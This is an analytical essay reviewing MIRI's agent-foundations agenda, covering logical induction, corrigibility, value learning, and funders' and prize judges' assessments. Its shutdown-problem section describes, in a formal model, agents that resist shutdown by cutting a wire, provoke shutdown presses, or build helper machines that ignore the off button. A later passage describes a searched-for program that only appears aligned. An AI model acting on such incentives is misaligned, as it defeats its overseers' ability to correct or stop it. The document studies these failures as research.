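Probability theory handles uncertainty about the world but not uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Its rules require a reasoner to be at least as sure of B as of A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that fact, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Someone who has not computed the digit should presumably assign a probability of 10% to its being a 7. Soares and Fallenstein asked how a reasoner with limited time for deduction could approximate consistent probabilities for all logical statements, and what set of initial probabilities would be satisfactory.

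By early 2016, MIRI's researchers had split the problem in two. A reasoner should respect known relations between statements, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims add up to at most 1. It should also pick up statistical patterns, such as how often each digit occurs in π. The researchers had an algorithm for each task, but the two seemed incompatible. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) then presented a single algorithm that does both.

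They treated the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and Pₙ(φ) is its price on day n. Meanwhile a "deductive process" slowly proves theorems, and Dₙ is the set it has proved by day n. A trader is a rule that decides each day, from the prices so far, how many shares to buy or sell. It is efficient if a computer can work out its trades for day n in time polynomial in n. The trader's cash and shares have a range of possible values on day n, one for each way of assigning true and false to statements that is consistent with Dₙ. The definition then has two steps:

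- A trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit.
- The market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

A reasoner whose probabilities satisfy the criterion is a logical inductor. Suppose the deductive process has proved that a program cannot output both 0 and 1, but nobody has run it. If the market prices each output at 60 cents, a trader can sell one share of each, collect $1.20, and owe at most $1. A market that kept making this mistake with new programs would give the trader unlimited profit at no risk. A logical inductor must therefore stop making it before the programs have run.

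*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the main theorem, which is that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. The construction gives every efficient trader a limited budget and merges them into one firm. On each day n, the construction searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever open statements turn out to be true. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. Over all days the firm gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so no trader in it can profit without limit.

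Many good properties follow from this one criterion. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the probability the reasoner assigns to the nth digit being a 7 approaches 10%. Its probabilities converge to a logically consistent limit, and it can hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradoxes of self-reference. Garrabrant and colleagues compared their algorithm with a list of desirable properties that others had proposed, some as early as 1950, which makes the result more convincing than if they had defined success afterwards. The properties were also demanding enough to exclude an earlier proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, which failed the requirement that a computer be able to approximate the probabilities.

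Even so, Garrabrant and colleagues called the result a "partial solution" and said it was impractical. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, it has no way of choosing what to reason about, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Because the criterion forbids only unlimited profit, someone could replace the first trillion days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. No finite record of a system's behaviour could therefore show that it meets the criterion. Soares and Fallenstein had also wanted "satisfactory" starting probabilities, but Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear what would count as satisfactory.

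### Vingean reflection

An agent that improves itself, or builds a smarter successor, has to trust a system whose actions it cannot predict in detail. If it could predict them all, the successor would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein named the problem of justifying that trust after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

In formal logic, an agent that trusts its successor because it trusts its own kind of proof ends up with inconsistent beliefs. An agent that trusts its successor without such a reason can put a task off forever, because each version relies on the next one to do it. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used a theorem-proving program to specify an infinite chain of systems in which each trusts the next, provided that none can delegate a task indefinitely. MIRI then planned to give the topic less attention, but in 2016 logical induction unexpectedly solved several of the topic's open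 problems. Demski and Garrabrant found that the results still covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that stop at a good enough outcome instead of looking for the best one.

### The shutdown problem

Under "error tolerance", Soares and Fallenstein asked for agents that accept correction, goals that switch on demand, and a safe way to keep an agent's impact low. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues reduced the question of correction to a small formal problem about a shutdown button. They wanted a case simple enough to analyse and did not expect anyone to fit such buttons to real systems.

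In their model the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) for normal operation, U_N, and another for shutdown, U_S. They need to combine the two into a single function U with these properties:

1. U rewards the agent for shutting down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
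3. U gives the agent no reason to cause the press.
4. U rewards the agent for building new agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of simply adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, because an agent that still gains by misleading its programmers will look for ways to do so that fall outside the definition of deception. They compared this approach to adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread.

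They proved that a fixed reward for shutdown also fails if it is too low or too high. In the factory described earlier, where a full day's output is worth 100 points, cutting the wire is worthwhile whenever shutdown earns less than 98 points, and provoking a press is worthwhile whenever it earns more than 100. The safe range narrows as cutting the wire loses fewer points. If it loses only 0.01 points instead of 1, the lower limit rises from 98 to 99.98.

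Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" makes the reward depend on what the agent did first. For a first action a, let N(a) be the agent's expected normal score if nobody presses the button, and S(a) its expected shutdown score if somebody does. After a press, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a bonus of N(a) − S(a). If the probability of a press is p, its expected total is

(1 − p)N(a) + p[S(a) + N(a) − S(a)] = N(a).

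The probability p has disappeared, so the agent gains nothing by raising or lowering it. After a press the bonus is already fixed, and shutting down still earns the most.

Unfortunately, S(a) has disappeared too, so the agent chooses its first action as though nobody will ever press the button. The bonus compensates it for any harm that its choice does to a later shutdown. Suppose the factory system can build a helper machine that adds 10 points of output if it obeys the button and 11 if it does not. N(a) is 110 with the obedient helper and 111 with the disobedient one, so the system builds the disobedient one. When someone presses the button, the system stops but the helper carries on, which violates the requirement on new agents.

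The bonus can also give the agent a reason to cause a press, because N(a) averages only the cases in which nobody presses. Suppose a machine in the factory breaks down on half of all days, so output is 100 on good days and 20 on bad ones. Ordinarily N(a) is 60. If the agent arranges for an alarm to press the button whenever the machine breaks, the cases without a press are all good days, and N(a) rises to 100. Designers can prevent this by defining N(a) as the average output if something held the button up every day. But the disobedient helper still scores higher under that definition.

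Later work confirmed the gap. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and colleagues had proved that the designs they considered do not meet the requirement on new agents. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) analyses a cruder version of indifference, in which the reward for shutdown equals whatever reward the system expects once it has reached the button. The system then still has a reason to avoid the button if getting there reduces its total reward. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which indifference does work. The main condition is that the agent's normal behaviour already leaves people watchful and able to shut down the agent and any subagents, which is close to assuming the missing property.

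The problem was still unsolved when MIRI stopped working on it, and it was the subject of one of the AI Alignment Awards contests. The most direct answer so far is *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which describes a way to convert any goal into one that meets every requirement except the one on new agents, and an extension meant to meet that one too. If the extension works, the formal problem that Soares and colleagues stated ten years earlier has a solution. The general question of what reasoning would make an agent treat itself as possibly flawed would still be open.

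The problem has also changed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with shutdown requests in general, limits the demand to specified circumstances, and drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to shut it down. The revision is sensible, but a design that fails the 2015 version because the agent provokes its operators into shutting it down could pass the 2026 version.

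### Value learning

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated value learning with a system that learns from labelled examples. If people label scenes of happy humans as good and scenes of suffering humans as bad, the simplest rule that fits may favour human-shaped dolls that mimic happiness. They asked how a system could notice what its examples don't settle and ask its operators about it. They also asked how it could build models of the world at several levels of description, and how it could infer the preferences of operators who are themselves part of that world. The philosophical problem on the list is how someone should act when they are unsure what they ought to do.

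MIRI gave value learning low priority in 2015. It planned to do more in 2016 but produced mostly preliminary work, such as an analysis of how errors might spread among humans who consult one another. By then it had moved the topic into a separate agenda on machine-learning systems. AI companies have since trained models on human preferences on a large scale, so many more people now work on the topic. But a model that usually behaves as people like may still have learned the wrong rule, and training does not reveal which questions the data left open.

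### The verdicts

| Topic | What Soares and Fallenstein asked for | Request met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | A theory of learning from inside the world, and a way to locate the objects of a goal in a model | Partly | Reflective oracles treat agents as part of the world but need unlimited computing power; locating goals works only for limited classes of models |
| Decision theory | A procedure that always finds the best action, and a theory of logical counterfactuals | No | Functional decision theory still needs logical counterfactuals, which nobody has satisfactorily defined |
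| Logical uncertainty | Consistent probabilities for a reasoner with limited time, and satisfactory starting probabilities | Largely, in principle | Logical inductors exist and are computable, but their guarantees are long-run and the algorithm is impractical |
| Vingean reflection | Justified trust in a smarter successor, without paradox | Partly | The results cover only limited kinds of agents |
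| Error tolerance | Agents that accept correction, switchable goals, low impact | Partly, since 2025 | A proposed solution exists for the shutdown problem; the general notion of corrigibility still lacks a formal account |
| Value learning | Ways to learn goals, notice ambiguity and model operators | No | MIRI did little on the original questions, and training on human preferences does not answer them |

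The verdicts on world-models, decision theory and Vingean reflection rely on Demski and Garrabrant's 2019 assessment, so newer results could improve them. The score is zero out of six if only complete answers count, and four if substantial partial results count too. Soares and Fallenstein's forecast was good either way, because they expected progress but doubted that full solutions would follow.

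MIRI graded itself in the early years. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) sets expected progress beside actual progress:

| Topic | 2015 expected | 2015 actual | 2016 expected | 2016 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | modest | sizable | sizable | sizable |
| Decision theory | modest | modest | modest | modest |
| Vingean reflection | modest | modest | limited | modest-to-strong |
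| Error tolerance | modest | limited | modest | limited |
| Value specification (learning) | limited | limited | modest | weak-to-modest |

Five of the ten results matched expectations, two were better and three were worse. MIRI deserves credit for publishing the misses, but nobody defined "modest" or "sizable", and the people who set the expectations also judged the results. In a strategy update from MIRI (2016), Nate Soares, its executive director, said he had written his comparison for 2015 earlier that year, so some of the "expected" grades may be recollections. Open Philanthropy, a large outside funder, found the work "especially difficult to evaluate" and organised its own reviews.

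The pattern in the grades is probably more informative than their average. Both pleasant surprises came from work on logical uncertainty or its by-products. All three disappointments were in error tolerance and value specification, the two topics with the most obvious connection to alignment.

### "Embedded Agency" redraws the list

*Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, October 2018) began a series of posts that reorganised the agenda around the question of how an agent can reason and act when it is part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant contrasted Alexei, who plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside her environment, is smaller than it, and is made of the same material. Existing theory explains Alexei fairly well, so the problems all concern Emmy.

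Demski and Garrabrant described the new list as largely a "refactoring" of the old one, a programming term for reorganising code without changing what it does. Decision theory kept its own heading. They grouped world-models and logical uncertainty under "embedded world-models", and Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning under "robust delegation", the task of handing work to a more intelligent successor. A new heading, "subsystem alignment", covered conflicts inside a single agent. For example, an agent that searches for a program to make money may find one that pursues its own goals and has a reason to look aligned in the meantime.

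In their overview they named ten major open problems, seven of them from the 2014 list. Logical uncertainty was still among the seven, two years after logical induction. Measuring progress by which items had left the list would therefore have missed what MIRI considered possibly its most significant technical result. Other items, including low impact and the detection of ambiguous training data, were missing from the overview even though they had not been solved. The new problem about subsystems exposed a gap in the old list, since researchers could have answered all fifteen of the 2014 questions and still had no method for preventing a search from producing a program that only appears aligned.

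The purpose of the list also changed. Soares and Fallenstein had chosen problems whose solutions would help people build aligned systems. Demski and Garrabrant presented theirs as an "intellectual puzzle" and said that in most cases they were not trying to connect a research problem to a specific failure in an AI system. They expected the benefits to come indirectly, from replacing confused concepts with better ones. Foundational research may well work this way, but if a solution isn't expected to have a specific effect on any system, nobody can test it by checking for that effect.

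### MIRI turns away

MIRI focused mainly on agent foundations from 2013 until 2017, when it moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this later research push had "largely failed", but he was not referring to the 2014 agenda. MIRI kept supporting the agent-foundations team on a smaller scale.

MIRI became more pessimistic about alignment research as a whole. In January 2024, Malo Bourgon wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* confirmed the change, although some technical programmes continued. In its June newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer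 Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. By December, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

These statements are about speed more than quality. The June newsletter praised the team's "stellar work". In a later discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that in their personal opinion the team had been a "slam dunk at the time" and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. Mathematical work on alignment also continued elsewhere. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, reported in 2024 that its American sister project had hired researchers for a learning-theory programme.

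### Too hard, or the wrong things to measure?

The simplest explanation of this record is that the problems were too hard. In his review of 2015, Bourgon wrote that the lack of progress on corrigibility might mean that it was less tractable than MIRI had thought, or that it had to wait for advances elsewhere. Vingean reflection supports the second possibility, since it seemed to make little progress until logical induction was developed. But if *Corrigibility Transformation* is right, the formal shutdown problem was tractable all along.

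The problems' difficulty is also hard to judge because so little work went into them. MIRI had three researchers at the start of 2015, six by the end of that year, and seven fellows and assistants in early 2017, some of whom worked on the newer machine-learning agenda. The 2014 list was MIRI's main priority for only about two years after publication. So few people were very unlikely to answer fifteen foundational questions in that time, even if the questions were only moderately hard by the standards of mathematics.

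A less comfortable explanation is that the list measured the wrong things. If logical uncertainty were a large part of what makes alignment difficult, a major advance on it should have made MIRI's leaders more hopeful, but they became less hopeful. This is not conclusive, because AI was advancing too, and a field can make progress while falling further behind. But MIRI's self-assessments also support this explanation. The agenda favored tractable problems, and progress was fastest where the questions resembled established mathematics and slowest on correction and values. The agenda left out subsystem alignment, which concerns a danger that arises directly when developers search for programs they do not understand, as they do when training large neural networks.

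Demski and Garrabrant argue that better concepts will help future developers even if no single problem corresponds to a single danger. This is a reasonable case for the research, but it implies that a count of answered questions is an inadequate measure of progress, because the count would not include improvements in developers' concepts.

The choice of problems probably explains more of the record than their difficulty does. More researchers might have completed the theory of logical uncertainty, for instance, but the existing result, though elegant, gives developers no practical way to check a system. The strongest evidence for difficulty comes from decision theory, where MIRI made the modest progress it expected two years in a row, but its researchers still could not say what it means for a program to take an action that it does not in fact take.

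## What outside reviewers made of the same work

MIRI's own researchers graded its work for 2015 and 2016. Outsiders assessed some of the same work in 2016, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was deciding whether to fund MIRI. The funder asked for the results that MIRI considered most noteworthy from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five. One, by Fallenstein and Kumar, was about programs that reason about themselves. The other four were about logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet published.

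Each of the four written papers had reviews from two of the funder's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Most of the papers had two external reviews, but Fallenstein and Kumar's had only one because few people had the right background. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the funder, reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. By these figures there were 17 written reviews. Nine, covering three papers, are public in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

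Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After discussing it with the advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its agenda. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. MIRI had graded its own work on logical uncertainty and world-models "sizable" in both years.

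The size of the grant is a poor guide to what the reviewers thought. The grant was for $500,000, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates it to August 2016. Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. But Open Philanthropy's staff doubted their own assessment and could see a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Many of their reasons for giving something also had little to do with the papers. They credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, hoped it would bring more people into the field, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

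### Good mathematics, solved problems and safer AI

A reviewer can judge whether a theorem is good mathematics, whether it solves the problem on the list, and whether solving that problem would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy divided these questions between outside reviewers and its advisers, according to an email reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016). The outside reviewers assessed the argument, its novelty, how hard the results were to get, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited deduction. Only the advisers judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, regardless of the agenda's merits, and how much it would help with AI risk to do more work of this kind. The division was sensible because a professor may be an excellent judge of a proof and have no view on AI risk, but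 it left the question of relevance to a handful of people whom the funder already consulted.

The answers differed most on Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which addresses the problem, described earlier, that a program cannot consistently trust every proof in its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar let it trust a slightly weaker logic instead. A program at level n can check a successor at level n − 1, which can check one at level n − 2, and so on. Each extra level requires assuming that one more very large infinite set exists. They also built a prototype that proves the required theorems automatically.

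The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This adviser expected AI systems to reason mainly by rules of thumb, and thought a system that relied on proofs could manage with a finite number of levels. Soares replied that finite levels help but do not address the underlying problem, which is that the best models of abstract reasoning cannot handle self-reference.

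| Paper | Was the mathematics good? | Did it advance MIRI's problem? | Would more such work help with AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | Yes, and few people could have done it | Yes, according to both advisers | One adviser rated it typical of safety research, the other below average |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Apparently correct, but not exciting | Not much | Average or below |
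| *Asymptotic Convergence* | Simple ideas, with gaps in the proofs | Hardly at all | Average or below |

The last two columns rest on four advisers' reviews, two of them for the first paper.

*Inductive Coherence* describes how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements so that they eventually respect the logical relations between them. An adviser objected that a system could meet this standard and still claim to be certain of things it had not proved, given any limited amount of computing. Soares replied that the research used simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, and was not aiming for perfection. When an outside reviewer complained about the algorithm's running time, he answered that earlier ideal theories of induction could not be computed at all, so a computable one was progress. These are fair defences of the mathematics, but they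 don't answer the adviser's worry about safety. Logical induction still has the same weakness, because its guarantees also hold only in the long run.

The advisers agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning. Soares also expected that practical systems would not be based on logic. He thought the main disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first. Developers have stayed with deep learning since then, which counts against his hope that research could change this but does not settle how hard alignment is without that understanding.

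### One enthusiastic review

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes a second grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the first. The funder now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Its main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine-learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, had a high reputation in machine learning, and was rated outstanding by at least one of the funder's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with all three qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work.

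The funder called the review a significant update, but said it would not generally make a comparable grant to any lab on that basis alone. It was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. In 2016 it had expected to need a stronger case for the agenda's relevance, impressive machine-learning research or some other new achievement before renewing its support in two years. The review came a year later and praised a theoretical result. The funder concluded that MIRI's research had a better-supported chance of being extremely valuable, but it still doubted the research's relevance.

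One enthusiastic review should count for less the more people the funder asked. If each qualified reviewer had a 10% chance of loving a result regardless of its value, the chance of finding at least one enthusiast among ten would be 65%. It also matters who the enthusiast is, because a researcher who already cares about AI safety is more likely to understand why MIRI chose the problem, but also to sympathise with it.

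MIRI had its own reason to discount reviews, because it had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more discussion with its staff. Soares gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which received the warmest external review, only a 10% chance of a good reception from outsiders. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the ideas that eventually make AI safe will probably have simple cores, which reviewers will think they could have found themselves. He saw difficult proofs as a sign that researchers are "flailing around" in a confusing subject.

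If reviewers' reactions really don't depend on progress, neither good nor bad reviews are evidence of whether the work succeeded. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) nevertheless quoted the funder's account of the favourable review. MIRI could reasonably reply that this reviewer understood the subject better than most, but that would be an argument for choosing reviewers carefully and giving them time, not for ignoring the unfavourable reviews.

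In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, this time with a committee as the grant investigator (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019).

### Dewey's estimate

Earlier in 2017, Dewey published *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. "Highly reliable agent design" was Soares and Fallenstein's heading for world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Dewey gave a probability of about 25% that this research would apply to advanced AI systems and about 75% that another line of research was more promising, with a question mark after each number.

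Dewey looked for cases in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and found none. The closest precedents, such as Solomonoff's theory of learning, didn't seem applicable, although two accomplished researchers told him that a related theory had inspired their work. He also worried that any practical approximation of MIRI's theories might lose the properties that made the theories attractive.

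Dewey lowered his estimate further because the work had few advocates among AI researchers. He recognised that unfamiliar writing and social distance might explain this, since he believed MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. But social distance was a less convincing explanation because he thought the reviewers had described MIRI's papers accurately, and because other MIRI topics, such as corrigibility, had attracted more interest from AI researchers.

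Because of these doubts, he estimated a chance of about 20% that a mature version of the theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, supposing that they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because other research might make the theory unnecessary. He favoured instead training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. A 10% chance was still enough for him to want some of the work to continue, because few other people would fund it, and he thought MIRI's size was about right.

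Soares accepted much of Dewey's summary but disputed its implications. In his reply under Dewey's post, he compared the mistakes he feared to an early 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which looked minor but was still causing security flaws decades later. He agreed that complete theories of reasoning had had limited influence on AI, but offered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful basic theory. Another reply from MIRI's side made the argument Demski and Garrabrant would later make, that solutions to the open problems should improve developers' general understanding rather than each prevent one particular failure.

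A theory with only such general benefits might produce none of the evidence Dewey had looked for, which could make it hard to distinguish from a theory with no benefits. Dewey suggested getting evidence sooner by testing whether the theory of logical uncertainty could explain how existing systems fail. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, has to estimate the outcome of a search it cannot finish.

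Other commenters questioned the comparison with Christiano's approach. One suspected his approach looked more promising mainly because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise. Companies have since used human feedback to train models on a large scale, so Dewey picked a line of research that suited the AI of the following decade. It is still uncertain whether that research will be enough to align much more capable systems.

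### Small panels and guessed motives

The reviewers found things that a count of solved problems would not have shown. In April 2016, someone keeping such a count could have credited MIRI with two results on logical uncertainty, one about logical relations and one about statistical patterns. An outside reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence*, the paper on patterns, found several problems in its main proof and asked whether the theorem supported MIRI's description of it. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications to fill the gaps.

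The two outside reviewers of that paper agreed that it was a minor result but disagreed about almost everything else. One listed nine related works, including one whose theorem already covered unbounded delays, while the other knew of no earlier work on unbounded delays. One thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results, and longer to write a correct proof, while the other thought a competent graduate student would need "a day or two". With only two reviewers, nobody could tell whether these were ordinary differences of opinion or whether one reviewer had misjudged the paper.

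Reviewing papers one at a time also hid part of their value. Soares agreed that neither paper on logical uncertainty was compelling alone. MIRI was interested in the apparent conflict between them, which logical induction later resolved. He had intended to submit the two papers as a single result, alongside a paper on game theory that he thought had a better chance of impressing outsiders. One adviser did notice the conflict and thought it might lead to something more exciting, an observation that a tally of solved problems would not have included.

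More reviewers with the same training might not have helped. A commenter under Dewey's post pointed out that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it, and named several people outside MIRI who knew its research well. The advisers' shared background is a serious weakness in their judgments about relevance, because the main dispute was whether theory developed outside machine learning could help at all. But it probably did not amount to simple bias against MIRI. Christiano, whose own approach was the main rival, had thought about the relevant topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work.

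The papers also did not explain their relevance to safety, which affected how the advisers judged it. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* wrote that the paper did not even suggest it was about safety. Another adviser had to "speculate on reasons why MIRI cares about logical uncertainty", and proposed that self-modifying systems might eventually adopt such a theory. Soares replied that this scenario was plausible but not high on his list of concerns. The second adviser had therefore judged the paper partly against a purpose that was not MIRI's main one.

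Soares found it very hard to explain the mathematical intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems. He hoped outsiders could judge those intuitions more objectively once MIRI had a record of solving, or failing to solve, the problems it chose. Such a record could show that MIRI was good at picking problems it could solve, but not whether solving them would make AI any safer, which was the advisers' main doubt.

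## Contests decided by judges

In a judged contest, a panel evaluates work from many strangers, much as Open Philanthropy's reviewers evaluated the work of one organisation. Entry requirements vary widely. The AI Alignment Prize accepted almost anything, the AI Alignment Awards called for short essays on two problems, and a $50,000 prize from the Israeli nonprofit ALTER required new mathematics for a single research agenda.

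### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, Mowshowitz and Slepnev offered $5,000 in prize money for technical, philosophical and strategic ideas about aligning AI systems more intelligent than humans. They excluded work on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems and gave entrants two months.

*Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) named six winners from more than 40 entries and tripled the prize money to $15,000. Scott Garrabrant won $5,000 for his taxonomy of Goodhart's law. Five others won $2,000 each, including Vanessa Kosoy, for proofs about agents that learn goals from each other, and Caspar Oesterheld, for work on which decision theories would emerge from different ways of training an agent. John Maxwell also won $2,000. The judges said they weren't fans of his overall proposal but liked the philosophical ideas that came with it.

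The organisers promised $10,000 for the second round and again paid $15,000. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018, *Announcement*) gave first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a long paper on the ways a learning agent can become misaligned. Garrabrant came second with a set of short posts, followed by Stuart Armstrong, Kosoy and Alex Zhu. Only 12 people entered the third round, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) made two awards. Kosoy won $7,500 for an essay explaining her research agenda, and Alexander Turner won $2,500 for two posts on how to keep an agent from causing side effects.

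The organisers suspected that two and a half months had been too short, so they kept the fourth round open until the end of 2018 and received ten entries. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev awarded $7,500 to Turner and $7,500 to Demski and Garrabrant for "Embedded Agency". Ryan Carey and Wei Dai won $2,500 each, and the organisers closed the prize.

| Round | Open | Entries | Entries per month | Winning entries | Paid | Paid per entry |
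|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Nov to 31 Dec 2017 | over 40 | over 20 | 6 | $15,000 | under $375 |
| 2 | 15 Jan to 1 Apr 2018 | 37 | 15 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 15 Apr to 30 June 2018 | 12 | 5 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 Dec 2018 | 10 | 2 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The four rounds paid $60,000 in all. (LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives a total of $50,000, but its figures for each round add up to $60,000.) Participation fell faster than the raw counts suggest, because the last round was open more than twice as long as the one before. However, the counts may not be strictly comparable, because the third-round figure is the number of participants, and until the fourth round one person could submit several pieces on different topics.

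The judges gave reasons for most of their choices, and the reasons varied. They called Garrabrant's taxonomy an excellent write-up and Oesterheld's angle new. They found Kosoy's agenda much more accessible than earlier writing on its subject and praised Turner's and Zhu's posts partly for the good discussion that followed. These are all sensible things to reward, but clarity and lively comments are different from progress on a problem, and the awards don't show how much of each the judges saw.

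The second round also started an argument about what the prize was for. Everitt and Hutter's paper ran to 67 pages and had obviously been in the works before the round opened. One reader saw no point in rewarding it if the aim was to stimulate research that would not otherwise have happened. Christiano, who was paying, replied that his long-term goal was a world where people who do good alignment work have plenty of money. If he paid only for work that the prize had caused, every winner would need to make it look as though the prize had made a difference, and judges would struggle to tell whether it had. Another reader agreed that judges should ideally reward both usefulness and added effort, but could not think of a way to select for added effort without strange side effects. Christiano's policy was probably right for a funder, but it means that the winning entries don't show what research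 the prize produced.

### Why people stopped entering

Slepnev thought the first rounds had benefited from novelty. The prize was small in money and prestige, and he expected that offering ten times as much would mainly attract bad entries. He also feared that fewer entries would make the prize less prestigious, which would reduce entries further.

Entrants and readers suggested other causes. One entrant guessed that about 30 people had tried early on and given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could write. Others felt that they were competing with professionals who already had funding and would have done the work anyway. One reader could not find a winner whose full-time project was something other than alignment. Turner answered that during the third round he had been researching molecule design and finishing coursework, and had developed his idea in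 his spare time, at perhaps five to ten hours a week.

A longer-term view was that the organisers should have committed to several years of prizes at the start, because a few people produce most of the valuable research, and such people would need more than a year to notice a dependable source of prize money and train themselves to win it.

Entries kept falling even though the share that won rose from about 15% in the first round to 40% in the last, and the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold. This contradicts one reader's argument that the decline should correct itself because fewer rivals give each entrant a better chance. It also supports Slepnev's doubts about money, but only weakly, because entrants didn't learn how many rivals they had until it was too late to enter. Novelty and discouragement are harder to separate. A full list of entrants would help, because novelty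 should wear off for everyone, while discouragement should drive away amateurs and leave the professionals. The organisers declined to publish one because, they said, much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners.

Slepnev said that he had suggested closing the prize and that he did not find it fun to work on a project that wasn't growing. The prize did not end for lack of ideas among alignment researchers. Several readers wanted it to continue, one of them every two years. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month. Readers reminded him several times, and one who later looked for the post could not find it.

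### The AI Alignment Awards

The next large contest was narrower. In November 2022, *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* invited essays of up to 500 words, with optional supporting material, on the shutdown problem and on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes. The organisers mainly hoped to find promising newcomers, and said they would award the largest prizes, of up to $100,000, only for exceptional work.

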